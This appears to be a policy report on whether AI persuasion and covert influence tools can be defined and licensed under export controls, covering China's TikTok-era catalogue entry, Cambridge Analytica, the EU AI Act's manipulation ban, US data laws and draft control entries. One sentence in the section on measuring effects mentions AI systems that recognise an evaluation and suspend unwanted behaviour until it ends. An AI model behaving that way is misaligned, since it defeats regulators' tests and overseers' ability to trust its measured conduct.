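China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Two ministries draw it up together, as the law firm Pillsbury's *China Tightens Technology Export Control Rules* explains. On 28 August 2020 they revised it for the first time since 2008. They added 23 technologies that need approval and changed the parameters of 21 existing entries, according to Caixin Global's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for US TikTok Takeover* (2020).

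The relevant entry is item 21 under information processing. The full entry reads "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" in *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology Exports* (2020), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. The four items added just before it cover speech synthesis, voice interfaces, the scoring of spoken language and the automatic marking of exams, and each lists component technologies in brackets. Item 21 has no such list, and it doesn't define "personalized" or set a technical threshold.

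Other translators put the phrase differently. Feng, Qu and Lee use "personalised information recommendation service technology" in *China's new tech export restrictions further cloud US TikTok sale*, while Caixin Global uses "information push service". The difference could matter to a political campaign. A program that finds people who are frightened about crime and sends them a message is clearly pushing information, but the message is hard to call a recommendation.

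On either reading, the entry covers far more than persuasion. Music apps and online bookshops, for example, use data analysis to personalise what they offer. But the entry doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that makes the same case to everyone. That is a large gap, because personalisation added little to a model's effect in the largest persuasion experiment. Item 18, on voice interfaces, includes "interactive understanding technology", which might apply to some chatbots.

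### The TikTok sale

The ministries revised the catalogue while ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was negotiating a sale. The US government had ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations after reviewing its earlier purchase of another app, Musical.ly, according to the law firm Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export*. Microsoft and Oracle were among the possible buyers. A sale that included the algorithm would now need a Chinese licence. Preliminary approval alone could take up to 30 days, according to The Standard's *Beijing holds key to TikTok sale under new rules says expert*.

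The catalogue doesn't mention TikTok or ByteDance, but the day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, who said items 18 and 21 were relevant to ByteDance. China Daily (2020) reported that Cui advised the company to consider "seriously and cautiously" whether to stop negotiating. CSET's translator thought Xinhua had quoted an academic instead of an official so that the leadership could still allow the sale.

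That sale never happened, and in April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The law also ruled out further cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm, but exporting the algorithm still required a Chinese licence. In September 2025 a Chinese official said that a settlement would include licensing the algorithm. A joint venture controlled by non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, and the venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

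The entry therefore gave China a say in the terms of the sale, and in the end China used it to bargain.

### Manipulation or a commercial asset?

Cui gave a public-interest reason for the revision, telling Xinhua that some advanced technologies "might affect national security and public welfare". That concern could include manipulation. But the entry does almost nothing to protect foreigners from it, because ByteDance was already using the algorithm on tens of millions of Americans and could continue without a licence. It needed a licence only to transfer the technology, so the control restricts who can own the algorithm without reducing any risk that it will be used to manipulate people.

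The neighbouring items also suggest a commercial motive. Software that marks English exams, for example, is valuable but hard to see as a means of manipulation. *Why is China Introducing New Export Controls?*, from the business advisory service China Briefing, describes the new restrictions as covering technologies based on Chinese intellectual property, or personalised products that had become politically sensitive abroad. The experts Feng and colleagues consulted warned of technology protectionism.

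China's rules against manipulation by recommendation algorithms apply only to services within China. Regulations in force since March 2022 forbid companies to use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require them to let users switch off personalisation. If the Chinese government saw item 21 as a safeguard against manipulation, it would probably have attached similar conditions to exports.

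China has also allowed developers such as DeepSeek to publish powerful language models that anyone can download. Officials have taken more interest when a foreign company wants to buy the developer itself. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese roots, complied with the rules on technology exports. As in the TikTok case, officials seem to be trying to keep a successful company's technology in Chinese hands.

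### Did Britain control a "weapons-grade" method?

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious in 2018 for using data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Its parent, SCL Group, was a British contractor that trained armed forces in psychological operations, or attempts to influence enemies and civilians during a conflict. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, later told the High Court that SCL had applied "a similar methodology" to elections, according to the judgment in The National Archives' *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix*.

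On 17 April 2018, Brittany Kaiser, a former director of business development at Cambridge Analytica, told a committee of MPs that the British government used to control exports of "target audience analysis", SCL's method for working out how to influence a group. She attributed this to documents from Nigel Oakes, SCL's co-founder. Kaiser added that this "would mean that the methodology was considered a weapon", and called the method "weapons grade communications tactics" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

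Only the statement about export control came from the documents. Kaiser inferred the rest, and the inference doesn't follow, because governments control the export of infrared cameras and fast computers without considering them weapons.

Her other answers also make it doubtful that the method was ever on a control list. She believed the designation had to be renewed every year or every few years, and that it ended in 2015 because nobody had renewed it. But an entry on a control list doesn't lapse because a company forgets to renew it. She also agreed that SCL would have had to notify the authorities before using the techniques inside Britain, and said Oakes had told her so, but an export control wouldn't require that.

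Kaiser may have been describing something else, such as an export licence, which does expire, or a restriction on sharing information that SCL had obtained through defence work. SCL did hold such information, and Wylie told the committee in *A Response to Misstatements in Relation to Cambridge Analytica* that the Ministry of Defence's laboratory had criticised the firm in 2014 for mishandling it. But Wylie's evidence doesn't connect that criticism with Kaiser's claim, so this explanation is only a guess.

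Some kind of control is still plausible. "Technology" in export law can include training and know-how, and SCL was selling both to foreign armed forces. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher who had interviewed many of the people involved, took the claim seriously and called for a review of how the government removes such restrictions in openDemocracy's *As Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections shut down, SCL Group's defence work*. But Briant relied on Kaiser's testimony, and the government does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied that the control existed.

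The phrase "weapons grade" probably came from SCL's marketing. Byline carries what looks like the firm's own publicity, which offers armed forces "a range of weapon grade communications solutions". Kaiser had used the phrase six weeks before testifying, to play down what Cambridge Analytica did. Briant's *Three Explanatory Essays Giving Context and Analysis to Submitted Evidence* quotes her as saying, "That doesn't mean that we're using weapons grade technology". She said the company was just using "really advanced science".

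### What the methods amounted to

Even if the control existed, it applied to target audience analysis, the older and simpler of the group's methods, which was designed for military campaigns. Kaiser told the MPs that this method used "a lot less data" than the psychological targeting that Cambridge Analytica sold in the United States. Britain would have left that data-driven targeting unrestricted.

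The data-driven method was also less remarkable than the company claimed. Elizabeth Denham, who then enforced Britain's data protection law as Information Commissioner, examined its systems and reported to the committee in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known techniques and commonly available technology. Its models predicted some characteristics of the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's own staff had doubted the results.

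Denham also thought the company might have exaggerated when it advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Wylie's evidence supports her, since many of those items were blank for 95 to 98 per cent of voters. But Wylie was arguing that the firm's methods were dangerous. He mentioned the blanks to show that the company must have needed the Facebook data, and he cited studies to show that psychological profiling works.

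Denham's findings are about what the company could do and don't settle whether Britain had controlled the older method. But they suggest that a control on Cambridge Analytica's techniques would have been very hard to confine to that company. In technical terms, the work was survey research and statistical prediction, which polling firms and advertising agencies also do.

Methods like these also spread without anyone delivering a product. Leave.EU, a campaign for Britain to leave the EU, received a pitch from Cambridge Analytica but said it never hired the firm. Briant's *Evidence for the US Senate Judiciary Committee on Cambridge Analytica* reports that the campaign's communications director, Andy Wigmore, said the method was probably useful "because we copied it". Wigmore gave inconsistent accounts of the relationship, so his remark doesn't prove how much the campaign borrowed.

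The evidence of a sale abroad is firmer. A company called Emic won two contracts from the Dutch armed forces in 2018, one for a two-week course that cost £27,846. OCCRP's *Governments Have Failed to Learn from the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* describes the training as a direct descendant of SCL's method. A control on methods would therefore have to cover lessons, and perhaps sales presentations.

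### Reading emotions and faces

A sentiment-targeting system might use emotion recognition, which is software that infers people's feelings from signs such as facial expressions. Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation can require a licence to export surveillance tools that aren't on its control list. According to the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, emotion recognition has many uses besides surveillance and doesn't automatically count as cyber-surveillance. It may count if it can monitor or analyse stored video, but the exporter must still examine whether the product is specially designed for covert surveillance.

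Suppose a German company sells software that secretly scans recordings of a protest and marks the faces that look angry. If the buyer is a police force that may arrest those people for protesting, the company could well need a licence. It probably wouldn't need one to sell the same software to a foreign political party that wants to send angry people a leaflet, because Article 5 depends on a risk of repression or similarly serious abuse, which a leaflet rarely involves. Article 5 also doesn't cover the software that writes the leaflet.

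In the United States, BIS proposed a control on facial recognition in July 2024. It would have required a licence for systems specially designed for mass surveillance or for scanning crowds, but not for products that check one person's identity, such as software that unlocks a phone. BIS drew the line by how customers use the technology because the same matching technique can serve both purposes. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without adopting the rule. The rule would not have covered persuasion, because facial recognition identifies people and doesn't influence what they think.

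### Personal data

The United States has done more to restrict the data that targeting depends on. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFA), which Congress passed in April 2024 together with the TikTok law, prohibits data brokers from supplying sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A company counts as controlled if, for instance, people or firms from one of those countries own at least 20 per cent of it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban, and brokers can't apply for a licence exempting them from it.

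The law's definition of sensitive data includes health, precise location, private messages, religion and a person's activity across different websites. It has no separate category for political opinion, but a campaign could infer much about people's politics from the data it does cover.

PADFA would stop a broker in Chicago from selling a Chinese firm a list of Americans with depression. But it applies only to brokers, which it defines as companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the people concerned, so an app that gathers data from its own users is not a broker for that data. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 fills part of this gap by restricting bulk data transfers from American companies to certain countries, whether or not the companies are brokers.

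Neither rule does much about information that is already public. Paleka and colleagues' AI agent compiled its dossiers from web searches, and GoLaxy drew on social media.

The TikTok law targets influence more directly, because many members of Congress feared that China could secretly change what TikTok showed Americans. But the law names ByteDance and TikTok and lets the president designate other companies controlled by the same four countries, so it wouldn't apply to an American company running an identical algorithm. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it relied on the danger from TikTok's data collection, not on the fear of manipulation.

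### How close each one comes

The table applies these measures to a system that finds voters who are afraid of crime and sends them messages about it.

| Measure | What it controls | What it would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's item 21 | A persuasive function, among others | The program that matches messages to voters, if a Chinese company hands it over | Use of the program on foreigners from servers in China |
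| EU Article 5 | Surveillance | A tool for covertly reading emotions, if the buyer may use it for repression | The messages, and ordinary campaigning |
| BIS proposal of 2024 (not adopted by January 2025) | Surveillance | A system for recognising faces in crowds | Everything else |
| PADFA | Data | Sensitive data that a broker sells to one of the four countries | Public posts, and sales to anyone else |
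| US TikTok law | A company | A platform controlled from one of the four countries | The same system under another owner |

Only China's entry describes something a persuasion tool does, which is to choose what a particular person will see. China could write it in one vague phrase partly because it needed no other government's agreement. Officials also seem to have discretion over what the entry covers, since a company in doubt can ask the ministry, as Cui in effect advised ByteDance to do. Wassenaar's criteria require a clearer entry.

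## Can a persuasion tool be defined narrowly enough to put on a control list?

A persuasion tool can probably be defined narrowly enough only if the entry covers covert influence systems and leaves out persuasive chatbots in general. Even then, a developer could avoid the control fairly easily by dropping a function or selling the parts separately.

Intrusion software was easier to define than persuasion tools because computers have protections and owners. The 2013 definition named the protections, such as antivirus programs and sandboxes, and BIS later made the owner's permission a condition of License Exception ACE. A persuasive message doesn't break through anything comparable, and the person reading it may have asked for it. People willingly submit to persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach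 to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024).

Permission is also harder to check. A bank can sign a contract letting a penetration tester attack its network, and the tester can show it to an official. A campaign that writes to a million voters would need permission from each of them, and nobody inspecting the software before export could tell whether the campaign would get it.

### Three possible markers

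For persuasion tools, deception is the obvious criterion to use in place of breaking a protection. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that step by deceiving them. But deception is seldom a fixed property of the software. Costello and colleagues got the same models to promote conspiracy theories with lies or to stick to accurate information, depending on the instructions. Models also produce false statements by accident, so a control list entry for software that makes false claims would cover every chatbot on the market.

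Manipulation doesn't always involve a falsehood either. El-Sayed and colleagues count exploiting someone's emotions as manipulation even if it leaves the person with no false beliefs. The EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead consumers if a company presents it in a distorting way.

Hidden identity is a more concrete criterion, because an official can check whether a program creates fake accounts or poses as a human neighbour. But a tool can manipulate people without hiding its identity, and scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Concealment is also a poor guide to persuasive power. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as weeks of covert argument.

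An entry could instead cover tools that exploit people's vulnerabilities. This comes closest to what worries people about sentiment-targeting, but exploiting a weakness and accommodating it can require the same software. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself. Their example is a system that draws on a user's history of burnout to offer reasons to take a break from work. Another system could exploit a user's anxiety to frighten them. Both programs infer a person's state of mind and adapt the message to it.

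### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has already written a legal definition of harmful manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, a different law from the dual-use regulation whose Article 5 covers surveillance tools, has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

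1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service there or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
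4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are easier to exploit because they are young or old, have a disability, or are in a difficult position such as extreme poverty. Like the first ban, it requires distortion and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof of an impaired ability to decide. Loneliness and grievance don't count as vulnerabilities under this ban, because anyone can experience them, although exploiting them might still violate the first. The same presumably applies to a fear of crime.

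The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission separates manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Suppose a shop uses software to read customers' emotions. The Commission calls this persuasion if the customers know about it and the shop uses the results to serve them better, but manipulation if the software reads them secretly so that the shop can offer a higher price when they are most likely to buy.

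Consent can make even subliminal techniques acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning program that uses them openly on people who have agreed to it.

These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on what the operator tells people and does with the results. The emotion-reading software could be identical in both shops. An authority investigating a shop can find out how it used the software, but an exporter has to classify the software before the shop has used it.

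The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban further. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the health benefit. So does a companion chatbot whose humanlike manner makes it more engaging, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

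The ban covers political persuasion poorly. A party's chatbot might pose as a neighbour and invent local burglaries to win a frightened person's vote. This is deceptive and may well change the person's decision. But the main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a changed vote is none of these. Wider harm to society is included as something that may compound the main harms. Prosecuting the party under this ban would probably require evidence that the messages had caused harm such as serious distress or violence.

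The Commission leaves much of this problem to a separate regulation on political advertising. That regulation requires explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target online political advertisements, and it forbids profiling based on especially sensitive data. It applies to advertising, so it would not obviously cover a private conversation with a fake neighbour.

### Who falls outside the ban

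The AI Act mainly protects people in the EU. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service "in the Union", wherever they are based. The Act therefore covers an American company that sells a manipulative chatbot in Spain, but it seems not to cover a French company that sells one only to a foreign ministry for use on that country's own citizens. In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Amnesty International criticised EU lawmakers for their reluctance to close this gap.

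If the French company ran the system itself from Paris, the Act could apply, because it also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems. Export controls, by contrast, usually apply when a company hands software over, but often not when it keeps the software on its own servers.

The Act also excludes systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool for psychological operations that a company sells only to armies would be exempt even inside the EU. So the ban does not cover many of the buyers that an export control on persuasion tools would be meant to restrict.

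National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a weak source, reported no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices by mid-2026.

In August 2026 the Commission gained its own powers to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The rules faced their first enforcement test that October, over incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how a court would read "purposefully manipulative".

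A newer ban in the same article has a much clearer marker. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording. An investigator can look at the image and ask the person in it whether they agreed. To assess a message about crime, the investigator might need to know who sent it, whether it was true, why the recipient got it and what the recipient did next.

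### A definition based on mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, define manipulative output as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. The exploitation or misrepresentation must also be likely to undermine people's ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion instead relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

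Unlike the AI Act, this definition does not require a harmful result. El-Sayed and colleagues separate the harm done by the process of manipulation from the harm done by its outcome. Persuading people to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is underweight, so the outcome is hard to predict. They think people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong in itself. A definition based on process also suits a control list, because an exporter can examine how a product works but can't foresee what will happen to everyone it is used on.

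They then identify six mechanisms of persuasion:

- trust and rapport
- making the system seem human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering and threats
- changing how choices appear, for example by making one option the default

Under these they list 37 features that may contribute. One is adapting to the user's sentiment, which made dialogues shorter and more persuasive in earlier research they cite. Others include politeness, praise, the use of "I" and remembering what the user said earlier. Any commercial assistant has several of these features, so requiring a licence for products with them would cover the whole industry.

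They don't propose a definition for a control list. They want developers to test models for manipulative output and train them to produce less of it, and a long list of features is useful for that. They also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. A developer can discourage the shaming, but an exporter has to decide whether the whole product needs a licence.

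### Three draft entries

Drafting sample entries and testing them is the best way to see whether these ideas would work on a control list. The three below were written for this report, and no government has proposed them.

| Draft | Wording |
|---|---|
| Effect | AI systems that can, within ten minutes, change the average opinion of a group of adults by 10 or more points on a 100-point scale, compared with adults who had no contact with the system |
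| Purpose | AI systems specially designed or modified to change people's beliefs or behaviour through generated messages or conversation |
| Functions | AI systems specially designed to do all of the following: (a) infer individuals' emotions, opinions or susceptibility from data about them; (b) automatically generate messages or conversation for those individuals; (c) deliver these in a way that conceals who is responsible for them; and (d) use the responses to adjust later messages |

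The functions draft copies the structure of the 2013 entry on internet monitoring, which covers only systems that perform every function it lists.

Seven systems make a reasonable test of a definition. The first is an influence-operation platform of the kind described in the GoLaxy documents, with profiles of its targets and a supply of fake accounts. The second is advertising software that writes personalised advertisements for a shoe company and keeps the ones people click on. The third is campaign software that holds a party's voter records and drafts messages that the party sends in its own name. The fourth is a health ministry's chatbot that tries to persuade smokers to quit. The fifth is a customer-sentiment dashboard that analyses an airline's reviews and shows managers what passengers are angry about. The sixth is a commercial general-purpose chatbot with an added paragraph instructing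 it to argue for a policy. The seventh is academic code that runs an experiment like those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

| System | Effect | Purpose | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-operation platform | Only if it passes the threshold in a test | Covered | Covered |
| Advertising software | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Campaign software | Depends on the model inside it | Covered | Not covered |
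| Public-health chatbot | Covered if it works well enough | Covered | Not covered |
| Customer-sentiment dashboard | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General chatbot with a persuasive prompt | Covered if the model is strong | Unclear | Not covered |
| Academic experiment code | Covered in the strongest set-ups | Covered | Usually not covered |

The draft definition based on persuasive effect works worst, because it could require a licence for an effective anti-smoking chatbot but not for an influence platform whose short posts each persuade hardly anyone, even if thousands of them together make a fringe opinion look popular.

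The purpose draft covers the influence platform, but also four systems that few people would want to require licenses for. Limiting it to political beliefs would exclude the shoe advertisements and the anti-smoking chatbot, but it would still cover ordinary campaign software and most academic experiments. Officials would also have to decide whether a chatbot that promotes vaccination is political.

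The functions draft gives the most sensible results, mainly because it requires concealment. Campaign software doesn't meet that requirement as long as the party signs its messages, but it might if the party used a front group. An experiment that secretly ran AI accounts on a public forum, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, could also meet it.

### What counts as designed to persuade?

The purpose draft depends on the phrase "specially designed or modified", which SIPRI says is difficult to apply to AI. States already differ in how strictly they interpret it. Most learning algorithms have too many uses to qualify. SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of intent at each stage of a system's development, especially in the training data. A developer who collects and labels data for one narrow task leaves a record of what the system is for.

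This would sometimes work for persuasion. It is hard to think of an innocent reason, other than research, to score each reply in a set of conversations by how far it moved a stranger's opinion. But most of the models in the persuasion experiments were ordinary commercial products with added instructions, and their training data would not indicate a particular purpose. SIPRI warns that controlling all transfers of such widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

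If adding a paragraph of instructions counts as modifying the model, a company could need a licence to export a chatbot with the paragraph but not without it. A buyer could then import the chatbot without the paragraph and type it in. If adding the paragraph doesn't count, the control-list entry leaves out a tool that has changed many people's minds in experiments.

Sales material would also be less helpful for identifying persuasion tools than it was for spyware. Hacking Team advertised that its product got past antivirus programs, but the European Commission observes that a system's manipulative aim usually doesn't appear in its instructions or promotional material. A seller could honestly call an influence platform a tool for "audience engagement". Other sellers exaggerate, as Cambridge Analytica apparently did, so an official who relied on brochures might control a mediocre product because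 of its marketing.

### Can anyone measure the effect?

A numerical threshold works for computers, but for persuasion tools it would be less objective than it looks. Nobody can calculate persuasiveness from a product's specifications, so the exporter would have to run an experiment on people, and the result would depend on several choices that the draft leaves open.

A system's measured persuasiveness depends on whose opinions are tested. In the largest experiment, people who had disagreed at the start moved considerably further than the average participant. A developer who tested a system mainly on people who already agreed could report a much lower figure. Regulators could learn little from a test in English on British adults about a system that a foreign government meant to use on its own citizens in another language.

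A control-list entry based on how much a system changes people's opinions would need an official set of test topics, because theVALUE measured would depend on the topic. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people's core beliefs are particularly difficult to change. A chatbot might move opinion by 15 points on an obscure planning rule and by 2 on abortion. Developers could also train a system to be unpersuasive on exactly the official topics. A test of opinions would also not measure a system's ability to get people to act.

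The draft measures how much a system persuades by comparing people who used it with people who had no contact with it. Simon reports that conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. If the comparison group read such a message instead, a 10-point effect would shrink to about 3 points. That smaller figure measures how much more the system persuades than a leaflet would. Since leaflets don't require a licence, this seems closer to what a licensing officer needs to know.

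The average effect in the largest experiment was about 9 points, so a control threshold of 10 points would fall in the middle of the commercial market, and a routine update could turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one. A threshold of 20 points would avoid this, but if the test used the average of all participants, it would exclude every system in the experiment.

It would also take a large experiment to tell which side of the line a product was on. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the exporter wants to know the effect to within 1 point either way with 95 per cent confidence. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

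n = 2 × (1.96 × 25 ÷ 1)² ≈ 4,800

That makes about 9,600 participants to test one product on one topic in one population. Asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them would reduce the number considerably. Even so, a small company might have to recruit thousands of people to learn whether it needed a licence, and repeat the test after each major update.

The system might also behave differently during the test. The Commission's guidelines mention AI systems that learn to recognise an evaluation and suspend unwanted behaviour until it is over. A dishonest exporter could get the same result more simply by testing the system with a weak prompt.

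The AI Act avoids many of these difficulties because it doesn't require a measurement. Authorities instead consider whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" member of the group it targets. The Commission borrows this idea from consumer law, which treats the average consumer as a matter of judgement, not statistics. Where a system tailors its manipulation to one person, authorities can look at the effect on that person. A regulator can apply this approach to a particular case, but it would not give an exporter the "clear and objective specification" that Wassenaar's criteria call for.

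### Selling the parts separately

Applying the draft definition based on functions requires no experiment, because an engineer could tell from the code and documentation whether a system performs all four. But a developer can avoid the definition by removing any one of them.

Removing profiling from a persuasion tool may barely weaken it, since personalisation added very little to a chatbot's effect in the largest experiment. A developer could send everyone the same arguments from fake accounts and keep nearly all of the persuasive power without needing a licence. Spyware makers couldn't drop the controlled features in the same way, because a program that doesn't hide on the device or send back the device's data is useless as spyware.

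A seller could keep all four functions by splitting them up. Suppose a foreign ministry buys an audience-analysis dashboard from one company and a tool for running large numbers of accounts from another. It downloads an open-weight model to write the messages. Its own programmers connect the three and add a page that counts replies. The ministry now has every function in the draft, but no company has exported a system that performs all of them.

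For internet-monitoring systems, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited an American rule against knowingly selling the parts of a listed system separately. A similar rule for persuasion tools could stop one company from selling the dashboard and the account tool under two invoices. It would not stop two companies that didn't know of each other from selling one part each, or the ministry from using a model it had downloaded for free.

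The monitoring entry also requires that a system work on a network as large as a national backbone, which limits the number of suppliers and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. A persuasion entry would have no comparable requirement, because the parts of a persuasion system are in everyday commercial use. An airline could buy the same dashboard, and any marketing department counts replies.

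Copying the monitoring entry's exclusion for marketing equipment would make things worse. It would protect ordinary advertisers but might also exempt most influence platforms, because companies paid to influence opinion can usually describe their work as marketing.

A tougher version of the functions draft could drop profiling and feedback and require only automatic generation and concealed delivery. That would remove the easiest way to avoid the control, since a covert influence operation can't do without concealment. But it would also cover products that companies use to teach their staff to recognise scam emails by sending them fake ones. The European Commission considers this training harmless under the AI Act, even though it can involve manipulation without the users' awareness. The products would need an exemption from the control list. Their makers would be in much the same position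 as the penetration testers of 2013, who also imitated attackers to train and test defenders.

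## Which part of an AI persuasion system could be licensed?

Suppose the Wassenaar members had agreed on an entry for covert influence systems, similar to the draft that lists functions. A company might never ship such a system in one piece. It might deliver a model, a program that manages accounts, a list of voters, a login or a few staff with laptops, and officials would have to decide which of these needs a licence.

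The best candidate for licensing is the program that runs the campaign, because it does the same job as the console in a spyware suite. Most of the other parts are free for anyone to download, have too many other uses, or never leave the supplier's servers.

### Software, technology or service

Export law divides intangible items into software and technology, and a service is neither. According to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, software that a control list doesn't describe needs a licence only if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology, meaning the information needed for those activities, needs one only if it is "required" for the performance or functions that put the item on the list. Brockmann thinks technology could conceivably include AI algorithms, training data and finished models.

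A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, could therefore fall into either category. The choice matters in the United States because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If weights are technology, a company may need a licence before a foreign engineer in its own office can work on them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) treats them as technology and warns that controlling them could shut out some of the researchers needed to make the models safer.

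| Part | Likely category | Could an authority see the transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| General open-weight model | Exempt, because it is public | Yes, but nobody needs permission |
| Model trained to persuade | Software or technology | Rarely |
| Conversations scored for persuasiveness | Technology | Rarely |
| Prompts | Technology, if anything | Almost never |
| Campaign software | Software | Sometimes, through contracts and invoices |
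| Audience data | Usually neither | Rarely |
| Hosted access | Service | Not at the border, but the supplier can keep logs |
| Campaign staff | Service, or technology if they teach | Sometimes, through contracts and travel |

According to Brockmann, authorities have to rely on special procedures, such as audits using digital forensics, to detect this kind of transfer, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. That seems too strong, because a company that sells software to ministries still has contracts, bank records and employees who may talk.

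### Models anyone can download

The public-domain exemption excludes most open-weight models from a control list, because developers post them on public websites and let people redistribute them. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as fraud, but those terms don't obviously restrict redistribution, so officials would probably treat these models as exempt too.

The exemption applies only to what the developer published. If a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it to persuade and sells the result privately, the new weights aren't in the public domain and could need a licence, unless the company also posts them online. The rules were similarly odd in 2013, when the researcher in Boston could publish an exploit more easily than mail it to Oslo. Few companies would give away their product to avoid applying for a licence, but a government might do so if it wanted its allies to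 have a persuasion tool.

Public models also weaken the case for controlling private ones. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. A government can control a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do, or it can control any model with a sensitive capability, however common that capability is. Hoefer takes the broader approach seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and notes that this approach is easier to administer.

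Neither approach works well for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, free model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so most private models would add little to what buyers can already get. The broader approach would require a licence for nearly every good chatbot.

### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly put model weights on its control list. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule restricted chips and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it did not restrict open-weight models.

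In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

Even if it had survived, the rule would have missed most persuasion tools. A common way to estimate the computing used in training is to allow six operations for each parameter and each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in the training text. The small model in the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

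6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is less than a hundredth of the threshold. A government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to license a huge number of ordinary models. Computing power may be a reasonable proxy for some dangers, but it is a poor proxy for persuasiveness, which rose only slightly with computing power in the largest experiment.

### What the developer adds

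A model trained to persuade fits the phrase "specially designed or modified" much better than a general one, because somebody changed it for that purpose. But the evidence of that purpose is in the developer's records, and an official can't determine it from the weights. The developer also may not need to send the whole model, because some training methods produce a small file of adjustments, often less than a hundredth of the model's size, which the buyer adds to a public model. A sensible entry would cover that file too, though the file would be even easier to miss than a full model.

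Training data may be a better target. Brockmann points out that raw data enable very little on their own, and that the way they are sorted and labelled reflects the developer's aims. Many arms manufacturers label their own data or commission a dataset, which makes it easier to tell what the finished model is for. For persuasion, there is a strong case that the scored conversations Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their second model are "required", because the model learned from them which replies change people's minds.

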